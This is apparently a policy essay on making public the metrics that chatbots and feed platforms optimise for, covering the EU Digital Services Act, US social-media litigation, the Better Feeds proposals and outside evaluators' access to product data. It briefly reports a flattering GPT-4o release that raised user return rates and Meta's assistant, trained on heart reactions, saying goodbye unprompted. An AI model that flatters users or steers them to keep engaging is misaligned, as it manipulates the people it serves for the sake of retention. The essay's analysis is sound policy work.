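The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being, including risks from addictive design and the design of their recommender systems. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Such a finding depends on a product's design and likely effects, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok meant to create a habit. The act also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which comes closer to disclosing what those systems optimise for. However, it was written for platforms that host other people's content, so it is less well suited to a chatbot that writes its own replies.

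In the United States, the 2026 litigation over social media has revealed more about companies' optimisation targets, including Instagram's goals for time spent, than any disclosure rule has. But a court case reveals goals years after a company set them, and the company can dispute what the goals meant. A settlement can also leave the target unchanged, as Meta's did in August.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US centre for technology policy, proposed a more direct approach in its 2025 report *Better Feeds*. The report recommends that platforms publish the signals and weights in their recommender systems, along with the measures they use to track long-term user value and to judge product teams. It also recommends that they run long-term holdout experiments and publish the results. These proposals cover training signals, launch metrics and staff rewards, which is more than any of the three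 state laws requires.

Although the proposals concern feeds, some would suit chatbots better. Publishing a feed's exact weights helps spammers, who can write posts to match them. Chatbots have no outside publishers competing for a place in their replies, so this objection is weaker for them, though rival companies might copy the weights. Even a short disclosure would help. For each major release, a company could state which result decided the launch, how D1 and D30 retention changed, and whether anybody objected. If OpenAI had published this in April 2025, readers would have known on the first day that the new GPT-4o brought people back more often and that some testers disliked it.

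Outside evaluators could check such statements by requesting the A/B test results and the written decision for the last consumer release. Anthropic and OpenAI have had evaluators working inside the companies since autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements in November with four organisations that each work within an agreed scope. Whether these evaluators can see product metrics depends on those terms. An employee's access might not include the consumer product team's dashboards, and a scope that covers dangerous capabilities could leave out retention. METR might also not ask for product metrics, since it is best known for measuring what models can do on their own.

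### When the target is a poor guide

Even complete documents describe a company at only one moment. OpenAI set a goal for daily users within six months of withdrawing a flattering model, and Facebook changed its ranking target in 2018. Slingshot AI may choose a different target once enough users return for the company to measure longer-term effects. An assessment of any of these products therefore needs a date, and a new launch metric is a reason to repeat it.

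The published documents are also incomplete. The excerpts from Ash's prompt leave some changes unexplained, and Meta's paper covers versions only up to April 2025. A company that publishes nothing may look better than either of them just because its row of the table is blank. It makes more sense to treat a blank entry as a reason for caution, because otherwise only the companies that report their targets honestly will suffer for it.

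A good target can still produce bad behaviour. Few people would have predicted from its incentives that Meta's general assistant, which was trained on users' heart reactions, would say goodbye for no reason. Targets that look worrying can also do less harm than expected. Ash, for example, is instructed to drop a subject when asked. When a product's behaviour differs from the prediction, the auditor should judge the current version by its behaviour and return to the documents to find out why. The target is more useful for judging what the company is likely to keep, remove or strengthen in the next version.
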